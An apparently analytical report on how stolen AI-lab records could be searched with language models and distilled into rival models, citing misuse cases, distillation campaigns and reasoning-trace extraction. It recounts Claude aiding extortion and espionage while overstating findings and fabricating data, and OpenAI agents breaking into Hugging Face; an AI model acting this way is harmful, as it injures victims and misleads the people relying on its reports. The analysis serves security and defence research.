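A thief who has copied a month of a laboratory's records has to find the useful projects before his agent can rebuild any of them. Finding them used to limit mass theft more than copying did, because someone had to read and translate the files and understand them well enough to tell which mattered. Su Bin took up to five days to mark 146 files and folders on the hackers' list, looking only at names. Reading the 630,000 files the hackers claimed to have taken, at one minute each, would have taken him more than five working years.

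Hiring more readers helped only up to a point, because each had to know the subject and the language, and each might reveal the theft. Thieves could therefore steal far more than they could use, and the volume and disorder of a company's files gave it some protection.

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, according to a Reuters story that NDTV published in November 2026. Reuters reported that the repository was dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers in the past, but that AI agents can now sift through that much material. The deterrent effect is a guess, because nobody can count the attackers who gave up. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain critical details of its models.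 But a thief would also want the ordinary code, to make sense of stolen transcripts.

### The cost of reading 100 gigabytes

A hundred gigabytes of plain text is about 100 billion characters. At four characters a token, and an assumed price of $2 per million tokens read, one pass through it costs:

100 billion characters ÷ 4 = 25 billion tokens

25,000 million tokens × $2 per million = $50,000

The same text is about 17 billion words, assuming six characters per word including the space. A person reading 240 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 580 years to read it. At $50 an hour, this would cost about $58 million, more than a thousand times the cost of having a language model read it.

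If a large laboratory's agents write 65 gigabytes a day, the lower of the two totals worked out earlier for Anthropic, reading a month of their text once with a language model costs about $1 million, and reading a year of it costs about $12 million. A government or a rival laboratory could afford either, though a lone criminal probably could not.

These figures understate the cost of reading a real trove. Logs and code are full of numbers, file paths and random identifiers, which use more tokens per character than English prose. The notes a model writes also cost more per token than the text it reads. One pass is rarely enough, because the first answers will lead the thief to new questions. He also needs experts to check what the model tells him. This table adds up an invented but plausible bill for 100 gigabytes.

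| Item | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First pass | 25 billion tokens at $2 per million | $50,000 |
| Extra tokens for logs and code | Half the text takes two characters a token instead of four | $25,000 |
| Notes | One token written for every 20 read, at $10 per million | $19,000 |
| Two more full passes | Each costs as much as the first, with its extra tokens | $150,000 |
| Checking | 1,000 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour | $100,000 |
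| Total | | About $344,000 |

The bill leaves out files that aren't text, such as scanned pages, screenshots of loss curves and recordings of meetings, which the thief has to convert first. He can save money by removing duplicates, which could shrink the trove a lot because agents open the same files repeatedly and each transcript includes another copy of the text. Some criminals have avoided paying by running their models with access keys stolen from other companies.

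Even if reading the files cost several times the total in the table, it would cost far less than the $100 million assumed in the earlier model for putting a trove to use. Adapting and testing what the thief finds is still the expensive part.

### From files to answers

The thief may want to know why the laboratory stopped using "the old mix", the dataset one agent mentioned in a note to the next. He could find out in six steps, all of which lawyers, journalists and companies use on documents they hold legally.

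1. **Convert.** A program turns slides, scans, code and logs into plain text and removes duplicates.
2. **Index.** It splits the text into passages and stores them so that he can search by word or by meaning. A search by meaning can find a passage about "last year's data blend" that never uses the words "old mix".
3. **Filter.** A small, cheap model discards failed installations and routine checks.
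4. **Summarise.** A stronger model writes a note on each remaining transcript, with a pointer to the original.
5. **Cross-check.** The model compares the notes with one another and with the originals. If one note has the old mix lowering the loss and another has it raising the loss, the logs should settle the matter.
6. **Ask.** The thief types his question, and the system collects the relevant passages and gives them to a model, which answers and names the files it used.

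Errors can enter at any step. A converter may turn a chart into an empty caption. A general-purpose model may not recognise the laboratory's private names, which are not in its training data, so the filter may discard a transcript because it looks like routine work on something called "mix". But if other stolen files explain the names, the thief can have a model build a glossary from them before it reads the rest.

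Summaries also have to be short enough for a person to read. If the model shrinks 25 billion tokens a hundredfold, one person would still need almost six working years to read the notes. Shrinking them a hundredfold again cuts that to about three weeks. But each round discards 99% of the text and may drop odd results, as the agents' notes did in Liu's games, and in research an odd result may be the discovery. The thief can go back to the originals, but he will only know to do so if something in the summary prompts him.

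### How much the machines miss

Legal document review is the closest well-studied task to searching stolen files. In a lawsuit, a company may have to search millions of its files for those relevant to the case, which lawyers call "responsive". Recall and precision describe how well a search works. Recall is the share of responsive files it finds, and precision is the share of the files it picks out that are responsive.

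Cormack and Grossman (2026) re-examined a law firm's test on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. An expert had read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 of them responsive. In that sample, a generative AI tool found 64 of the 73 (87.7% recall) and also picked out about 160 documents that the expert had rejected (28.6% precision). An established process, in which an older kind of machine learning chose documents and junior lawyers made the final decision, reached 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision.

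Cormack and Grossman showed that most of the generative tool's lead, which headlines had reported as a victory, came from the junior lawyers, who had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted. When the lawyers had the final say over both systems, the older one found 64% of the responsive documents and the generative one 59.5%. Without the lawyers, the older system found 97.2% and the generative tool 88%, although the older system would have needed far more human review to reach that figure. A simple classifier trained on 2,000 of the lawyers' decisions did about as well as the generative tool. It ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparation.

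That last result is useful to a thief because he can filter the transcripts without an expensive model. If someone who knows the field labels 2,000 of them, a cheap program can sort the rest.

Human reviewers also disagree about which documents to accept. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the junior lawyers had accepted. Both accepted only about a third of the documents that either accepted, and earlier studies of professional reviewers found similar or lower agreement. Human review was therefore limited in quality as well as speed, and another person in Su Bin's place might have marked a rather different set of C-17 files.

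Precision can fall sharply when useful documents are rare. In the opioid sample, the generative tool wrongly selected about 17% of the non-responsive documents. If a trove held a million transcripts and 1,000 were worth having, the same error rates would give the thief about 880 useful transcripts mixed with some 172,000 useless ones.

This is probably too pessimistic. The opioid files came from one company's collection, where relevant and irrelevant documents can look much alike, whereas a failed software installation looks nothing like a new training method. Cormack and Grossman cite a 2009 test on 569,034 emails, of which at most 1.5% were relevant to any one topic. The systems found 69% to 87% of the relevant emails, and 67% to 88% of the emails they selected were relevant. The opioid test may overstate how well the models would do for a thief, however, because they could have learned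 about the famous litigation from the press but could not have learned a laboratory's secrets that way.

Other kinds of document sorting give similar results. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared two human screening methods with two runs of GPT-5.4 at selecting studies for a literature review on a difficult subject. All four found between 82% and 83% of the eligible studies while discarding more than half of the studies screened. The researchers advised against letting a model exclude documents without human supervision.

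A thief has less reason to follow that advice. Unlike a lawyer, who may have to answer to a judge for missing a document, a thief who finds 80% of the valuable transcripts loses only the other 20%. He can also keep the files the model rejected and search them again later with a better one.

Models miss more when they summarise a great deal of text at once. *Gavel* (2026) tested models on the documents of whole legal cases and checked their summaries against a list of facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro included 63.6% of the listed facts when a case ran to about 32,000 tokens, but only 47.9% at 512,000. Its precision did not fall, and models in general left facts out more often than they made them up. Newer models probably do better, and a thief can reduce the problem by feeding the model one transcript at a time. But omissions are harder for him to catch than inventions, because he may discover that a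 step size was invented when he tries it, while nothing in a summary alerts him to an experiment that it leaves out.

### What thieves have done with models so far

Criminals and spies already use language models to sort stolen files. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports on customers it has banned. It can see what they asked Claude to do, but usually not what they did with the results.

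Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including a defence contractor, a bank and several healthcare providers. He threatened to publish the victims' files rather than lock their computers. Claude extracted thousands of personal records from the stolen data and organised them for sale or blackmail. It also analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and wrote ransom notes that included each victim's own figures.

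Anthropic's reconstruction of one extortion note lists hundreds of gigabytes of technical data, manufacturing processes and quality-control records with failure rates. The model had evidently identified these as things the company would not want a competitor to see. That is much easier than learning to manufacture anything from them, and it is enough for a blackmailer, who only has to frighten the victim.

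The GTG-1002 espionage campaign came closer to a search for know-how. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. At one technology company, the group had Claude search databases, pick out proprietary information and sort it by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example of such an operation, Claude worked for two to six hours, then wrote a summary report. A person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

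That is roughly one minute of human work for every twenty minutes of Claude's, and Claude could work on several targets at once. The person doing Su Bin's job only had to read a report and approve it. However, the files in the example were mainly user accounts and passwords, which have a fixed form and an obvious use. Judging which of two experiments is worth repeating takes more understanding.

Claude's mistakes also slowed the group down. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries, so the group had to check everything it reported. A thief who uses a model to read stolen research records could run into both errors. The model might report a breakthrough that the laboratory had published a year earlier, or a 2% gain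 that appears in no log. A program can catch the invented gain by searching the original file for the number. Recognizing the published result takes a person or model that knows the literature well.

Thieves have since processed larger volumes of data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which individual operators processed more stolen data than anyone could by hand. A Russian espionage group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes. A single French-speaking activist built a search engine over tens of millions of rows of personal data, matching records from old breaches with files he had stolen himself. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect documents, and another program summarised and scored them in the style of intelligence reports. This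 pipeline was much like the one above, but the documents were public.

The Russian group provides the closest example of thieves recovering a design. It stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, a short time for such a complicated product. It recovered the product's architecture, parts list and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. Anthropic did not specify how much of this work Claude did. As with the aircraft, there is no public evidence that the group's sponsors built anything from the stolen kit.

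### Defenders reading an agent's log

Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its own investigation of GTG-1002. A break-in in July 2026 was a better test of whether one company's model can follow the work of another company's agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran analysis agents over the full log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days.

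Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Its later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), grouped about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the encrypted material.

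Most of the agents' actions had failed, so Hugging Face had to find the few that mattered among thousands. It did this with a model that anyone can download and that OpenAI had not made. A thief with stolen research records would face the same problem and could solve it the same way, and no provider would see what he was reading.

A thief would probably meet less resistance from commercial models than Hugging Face did, because a log of training runs contains nothing that looks like an attack. Anthropic caught the thieves described in its reports while they were using Claude to break into computers. Someone who only asks a model to summarise experiments looks like any other researcher. Sending a laboratory's secrets to that laboratory's own model is still risky, so the thief has another reason to run an open model.

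But Hugging Face had advantages that a thief would lack. It could compare the log with records from its own systems, and it knew what those systems were for. The log was also small. At 500 tokens an event, it would come to about nine million tokens, nearly three thousand times smaller than a 100-gigabyte set of stolen files.

### False documents

A laboratory could make bulk reading less reliable by planting false records among the real ones. Before language models became common, researchers had built systems that wrote false documents automatically. One system, FORGE, replaced the technical terms in a document with related ones from a specially built map of the subject. Its successor, WE-FORGE, did not need the map but could replace only single words. It sometimes chose a synonym, so the altered document still revealed the secret.

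*Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to create fake documents. The program blanks out important phrases and has the model fill the gaps with text that fits the context but is less likely to repeat the original words. It leaves the title and first sentence unchanged so that a thief doesn't skip the fake as irrelevant. More than 40 volunteers reviewed over 1,400 fake documents, and the method produced more convincing ones than the earlier approaches.

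If a laboratory added nine fakes for each real document in a 100-gigabyte archive, a thief's cost to read everything once would rise from $50,000 to $500,000. That alone would not stop a government. Acting on a fake, such as a training recipe with a plausible but wrong step size, would hurt the thief more. The thief could test all ten versions on small models, but some mistakes show up only in a large run.

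It is still uncertain whether models are easy to fool in this way. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes recent arguments that agents may be especially easy to deceive because they read and act on whatever text they come across. However, Hugging Face's agents distinguished the attackers' decoys from real damage. Hu and colleagues' study also used human volunteers to judge documents, whereas a thief's model could compare each document with thousands of others.

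That comparison would make transcripts hard to fake. If a planted summary gives a step size of 0.0006, but the settings file, the command and every line of the log give 0.0003, the model has a good chance of detecting the mismatch. The laboratory would have to forge all of those records to match. Decoys are more promising for documents that stand alone, such as a strategy memo or a one-page recipe.

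The laboratory's own agents read the same folders and could follow a false recipe as easily as a thief's agent. To prevent this, the laboratory would need a list of its fakes that its agents can check, but a thief who finds the list can remove those fakes from the stolen files.

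## Training a model on stolen transcripts

A thief can also use transcripts without understanding them, by training his own model on them so that it behaves more like the agent that wrote them. This is called distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities.

Distilling stolen transcripts into a student model might capture skills that a thief couldn't learn by reading them. Mythos Preview's transcripts don't explain its skill at speeding up programs, but they contain many examples of it. A student model trained on them might pick up the skill as apprentices pick up tacit knowledge, by copying someone who has it.

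### How a model learns from a transcript

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which takes a model that has finished its main training and trains it further on examples of what it should write. To a model, a transcript is one long string of tokens containing the instructions, the reasoning, the commands and the computer's replies. The student reads the string from the start and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training changes its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token the teacher actually wrote. The loss for one transcript is:

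L(θ) = −(1/M) × Σₜ mₜ × log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the student's weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the student assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. The number mₜ is 1 if the teacher wrote the token and 0 if it came from the instructions or a program. M is the number of tokens the teacher wrote.

Suppose a transcript records how an agent responded when a training run's loss jumped. The student model is given the transcript up to the agent's decision to skip a suspect batch of data. If the student assigns a 5% probability to a key token in that decision, the token adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the student's training loss. If training raises the probability to 60%, the token adds about 0.5. After training on thousands of such transcripts, the student should be more likely to test one cause at a time when a run goes wrong, even one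 it has never seen.

The zeros for program output keep the student from learning to write that output, because it might then invent an experiment's result instead of running the experiment. A thief might include the results in training, hoping the student would learn to predict how experiments turn out. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on research records.

The student would also copy habits that are useless outside the laboratory, such as calling internal tools that the thief doesn't have. Before training, he could have another model rewrite those calls to use his own tools. He would have reason to be thorough, because a released model that mentions a rival's private software is evidence of theft.

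### Choosing what to imitate

A student trained on every transcript learns the teacher's mistakes along with its successes, so developers usually keep only the transcripts in which the agent succeeded. This is easy for software, because a program can run the tests. Research is harder to filter, because a careful experiment that rules out a bad idea gets a poor score even though it is good work, and a run with a hidden bug can get an excellent score.

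Filtering by outcome also discards failed attempts, which a thief can use to train a model to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Sessions like those where Anthropic's researchers went off on detours would be well suited to this training.

Reinforcement learning usually follows imitation. The model attempts tasks many times, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. It learns little from a task that it never solves. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of solving the task at least once in 16 tries. If imitation has raised its success rate to one in ten, the chance is 81%. CNAS (2026) describes this as a flywheel, in which a fine-tuned model can solve more of the problems, so it learns from harder ones and develops better strategies.

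Stolen records could also supply tasks for reinforcement learning. A transcript that includes a goal, the starting code and correctness checks gives a thief most of what he needs to set his own model the same problem and score it automatically. He still has to pay for the computing. At $2 per chip-hour, one round of 10,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each costs $320,000 if an attempt takes one chip-hour. If each attempt involves training a small model for 100 chip-hours, the round costs $32 million. Reinforcement learning on AI research is therefore much more expensive than on ordinary programming.

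### What open projects have achieved

Academic and company researchers have published several attempts to train models on agents' transcripts, nearly all for software repair. They report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. For each report, the agent has to change the code so that tests it can't see will pass.

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang, Neubig and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 491 successful transcripts from stronger models. The share of problems it solved rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Failed attempts were useful too. The team trained a second model on both successful and failed attempts to judge which of several tries was best, and using it to choose raised the share to 32.0%.

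*R2E-Gym*, *SWE-smith* and *Skywork-SWE*, all from 2025, started from the same Qwen model. The first two trained it on transcripts from Anthropic's Claude models, and *Skywork-SWE* tested how the trained model's score grew with the number of transcripts. *SWE-Lego* (2026) started from a newer Qwen model and left the teacher model's mistaken steps out of the loss, so that the student could read them as context without learning to repeat them.

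| Project | Student | Transcripts used | Score after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | About 3,300 | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | About 5,000 | 40.2% |
| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | About 8,000 | 38.0% |
| SWE-Lego | Qwen3-32B | About 18,000 | 52.6% |

The projects used different teachers, tasks and scaffolds, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adding transcripts. SWE-smith did slightly better than Skywork-SWE with fewer transcripts. All the projects used very few transcripts compared with what a large laboratory produces. Anthropic's monitoring figures imply that its agents produce 50 to 100 million a week. If so, a thief who kept one in 5,000 from a single week would have 10,000 to 20,000, about as many as the largest project in the table.

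### From copying style to copying reasoning

In 2023 there was good reason to think this kind of imitation wouldn't work. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the fine-tuned models were about as good as ChatGPT. But on tests of particular abilities, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that were well represented in the training examples. They had learned to sound confident and well organised, which was enough to impress the raters.

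Since then, the open models that people start from have become much better, and the training examples now include long reasoning as well as answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when they made it reason for longer. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability and learned from the examples how to use it.

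*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that training a small model on a strong model's reasoning worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. A 32-billion-weight model trained only by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the same competition, while a similar model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek's large R1 model scored 72.6%.

Gudibande and colleagues' result still partly holds, because a student model improves mainly on the kinds of tasks its training examples cover. But a thief with transcripts of AI research has examples of exactly the work he wants his model to do.

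### What the full reasoning adds

Commercial models usually show customers only a summary of their reasoning, whereas a laboratory can keep the full text of its own agents' reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, gives some idea of how much this difference matters. It describes two training runs that started from the same student model. One student learned from what a customer can see, which is final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The other learned from the teacher model's exact reasoning. Both trained on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI then tested them on two measures of hacking ability.

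日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports each student model's scores when it could think for as long as the test allowed. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as web browsers.

| Student learned from | ExploitBench, after fine-tuning | ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | SEC-bench Pro, after fine-tuning | SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning |
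| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 13.9% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 30.6% |
| Full reasoning | 20.3% | 36.0% | 13.3% | 38.4% |

The full reasoning helped on both tests, but a light round of reinforcement learning helped more. It raised the student trained only on summaries above the level the full-reasoning student had reached before reinforcement learning. A thief with summaries and enough chips may therefore do better than one with full transcripts and few chips. At a much tighter limit on thinking, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, 18.0% to 13.6%. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) likewise reports that, after the extra training, the full-reasoning student was ahead only at the largest thinking limit.

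OpenAI ran the study on its own models while arguing for tighter protection of their reasoning. It tested one kind of student model and says it will try others. The result is still the closest thing to a measurement of how valuable full transcripts are.

A thief may also be able to fill in reasoning that is missing from the transcripts. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trained models to reconstruct a teacher model's reasoning from questions and the teacher's answers and summaries. Student models trained on the reconstructions did better in mathematics, science and coding than those trained on the answers and summaries alone. The reconstructions can be useful for training even if they differ from the teacher's actual reasoning.

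### Distillation through public services

Most of what is known about unauthorised distillation comes from companies that say they are its victims. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of running campaigns to copy Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
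| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and Claude's grading of other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, use of computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and managing several tools |

Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others were used to collect good answers for direct training, or to have Claude produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. During its campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, account details and, for Moonshot, a match with the public profiles of senior staff.

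The numbers were much larger by September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises Anthropic's next account, which named seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and 12.1 million in fourteen days of July to DeepSeek. It says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude expose its reasoning, and used the results for supervised fine-tuning of its Qwen models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed live conversations with their own customers through Claude and kept its replies as training data.

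The companies have said little in the accounts that report these accusations. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell. At a meeting in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was an ordinary technique and that they would act on proven theft, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. People in the Chinese industry also credited its progress to better algorithms and model designs.

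The American government has sided with the laboratories. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that names six companies. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it. It advises American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly make their answers to suspected distillers less useful for training.

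The advisory says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period and months after R1's release in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the advisory doesn't say so. It also doesn't say how much of any model's ability came from distillation, which a laboratory would need to know to judge the damage.

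Distillation also has defenders in America, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who has called it an important principle of open-source development. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models. A trade in transcripts therefore already exists, and a thief who stole a laboratory's records might find buyers in it.

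### Reading the withheld reasoning

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that hiding a model's reasoning did not fully protect it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send customers' software an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and the researchers found a way to recover readable text from all three. On 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely tracked the length that the companies reported for the original, but the researchers could not confirm that the text matched word for word.

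They also collected 315,320 encrypted blocks that developers had published with their agents' logs. The recovered text contained 182 passwords, keys and other credentials, and 367 pieces of personal information. The developers could not have checked for these because they couldn't read the blocks. Someone who publishes or loses a transcript may therefore reveal more than they can see in it.

The researchers told the companies before publishing, and the same attacks then stopped working. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that a different flaw exposed the reasoning of OpenAI's models until 23 October. OpenAI says that in its own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original protections and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra's.

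OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another effort to extract its models' reasoning, which began in July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It linked a core group of the users to people associated with Moonshot.

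Panfilov and colleagues also looked for signs that other companies had trained models on extracted reasoning. They gave several open-weight models 90 questions along with the first few words of a commercial model's reasoning. Kimi K3 often continued in much the same way as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, did not resemble Claude in this way. But similar text can have other causes, and The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* quotes the researchers warning that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". A laboratory would have the same trouble proving that a rival had trained a model on its research records.

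### What internal records add

A rival that distils a model through a public service has to query it for each example, while someone who steals a laboratory's research records gets all the examples in them at once.

| | Outputs from a public service | Internal research records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Usually a summary | The full text, if the laboratory keeps it |
| Tasks | The distiller has to invent them | The laboratory's real research problems |
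| Results | The distiller runs the experiments himself | Already measured, often on large clusters |
| Corrections | From the distiller's own staff | From the laboratory's experts |
| Defences during collection | Bans, filters and altered answers | None once the thief has the files |
| Follow-up questions | As many as his accounts allow | None |

The last row matters because a distiller whose student fails at some kind of task can get a thousand more examples of it from the teacher. He can also switch to a better teacher on the day it comes out, as MiniMax did. A thief has only transcripts of what the agents happened to be working on, perhaps 50,000 about one cluster's faults and three about the topic he cares about. A sensible thief would also train on public outputs to fill the gaps.

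One successful break-in could also yield as much text as Alibaba's campaign, which took three months and 3,500 accounts and is the largest Anthropic has reported. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges came to 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. Anthropic's internal agents write roughly 16 to 130 billion tokens a day, by the estimate given earlier, so they would write that much in two to nineteen days.

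*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large laboratories, says that a student model's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs and partly on the computing power available to train on them. A thief who steals transcripts in bulk has plenty of outputs but still needs the computing power to train on them.

### Coding skill and research skill

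The evidence that skills transfer is strong for coding. The open projects measured transfer on software bugs, and the companies Anthropic accused mostly wanted coding, tool use and reasoning. OpenAI's study found that lessons from programming and defensive security carried over to hacking, a related skill. None of this work tested whether training a student on research transcripts helps it choose better questions, design better experiments or abandon dead ends sooner.

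One reason to doubt that it would is that a student model mostly learns what its teacher can do. If it learned from the agents whose papers Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected, it would pick up good engineering and probably the bad habit of dropping ambitious ideas after a small test.

A laboratory's records also contain the judgement of its human experts. Each time an expert corrected an agent, the transcript gives a student model an example of that judgement, along with the agent's plan as an example of what to avoid. These corrections are much rarer than bug fixes. But s1 shows that a thousand good examples can be enough when the student already has most of the ability, and a month of a large laboratory's transcripts would contain far more than a thousand corrections.

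If training on stolen transcripts works, a theft would stay useful for longer. A stolen training recipe loses value as algorithms improve, but a model that has learned to find the cause of a crash can still do so on next year's runs. Debugging is probably the first research skill that would transfer, because it is closest to the software repair that student models can already learn and because a program can check whether the crash is fixed. Choosing what to work on is the least likely to transfer, because the results can take months to appear and even then it is hard to tell a good choice from a lucky one.

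## Stealing records compared with recruiting or spying on staff

A rival that wants a laboratory's research skill can train a model on stolen transcripts or offer the laboratory's engineers better pay. A spy can similarly break into the servers or find someone who will talk. When RAND asked security experts in 2025 how AI insights might leak, they worried most about leaks through people.

### What the experts feared

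Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could get an algorithmic insight, grouped into nine categories. They took 38 of the 44 from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The other six matter mostly because someone can put an insight into words or read it off a screen. They include hidden recorders, reading over a researcher's shoulder, approaching former employees, and elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation so that the other person gives something away without noticing.

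The experts judged how feasible the routes would be for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state that spends years and up to $1 billion. Their top concern was consistently human intelligence, meaning attacks that work by influencing people, including bribes, threats, seduction and planted job candidates. They thought that even the amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems, gullible staff and talkative former employees.

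A feasibility rating shows how easily an attacker could use a route, but not how much they would get from it. A spy at a conference dinner will probably learn something, but it may be a single trick. The experts also met in May 2025, before agents did research on today's scale. They would probably still rank human intelligence high today, because gossip is no harder to collect, but an attacker who reached the files would now find much more in them.

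Many thefts also involve both a person and records. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Prosecutors had charged him with stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to NDTV. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the indictment as an example of the danger from former employees. But Ding took the documents even though he already knew whatever he had learned at Google. An employee's value to a spy probably depends at least as much on the files she can open as on what she knows.

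The table compares the two targets for a thief who has to choose between them.

| | Taking research records | Recruiting or spying on staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount at once | Every project that the stolen account can open | What one person knows, or what people say in one room |
| Completeness | Code, settings and failed attempts, but few reasons for choosing a project | Reasons and priorities, but few exact settings |
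| Detection | Copying can leave traces in logs, if someone checks them | Talk leaves no trace, but the person approached may report it |
| Cost | Possibly low to get in, much higher to use what he takes | A competitive salary, or a patient spy |
| Legality | Normally a crime | Hiring is legal, while bribery and bugging are not |
| Explanation | Only what the files contain | The person can answer questions |
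| Learning | The records stay as they were | A recruit keeps learning |
| Ageing | Facts go out of date from the day of the theft | Facts go out of date just as fast once she leaves, but her skill lasts |

### What one account can open

A break-in by security researchers is the best evidence of how much an intruder can reach through one account. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how the start-up Hacktron used one OpenAI employee's account to get from the company's public forum to its main code repository in less than 72 hours in July 2026. The researchers submitted a harmless change to prove they had access, and stopped without reading the code. They thought accounts like this one might also have led to Slack messages and emails, because staff can connect those services to OpenAI's tools.

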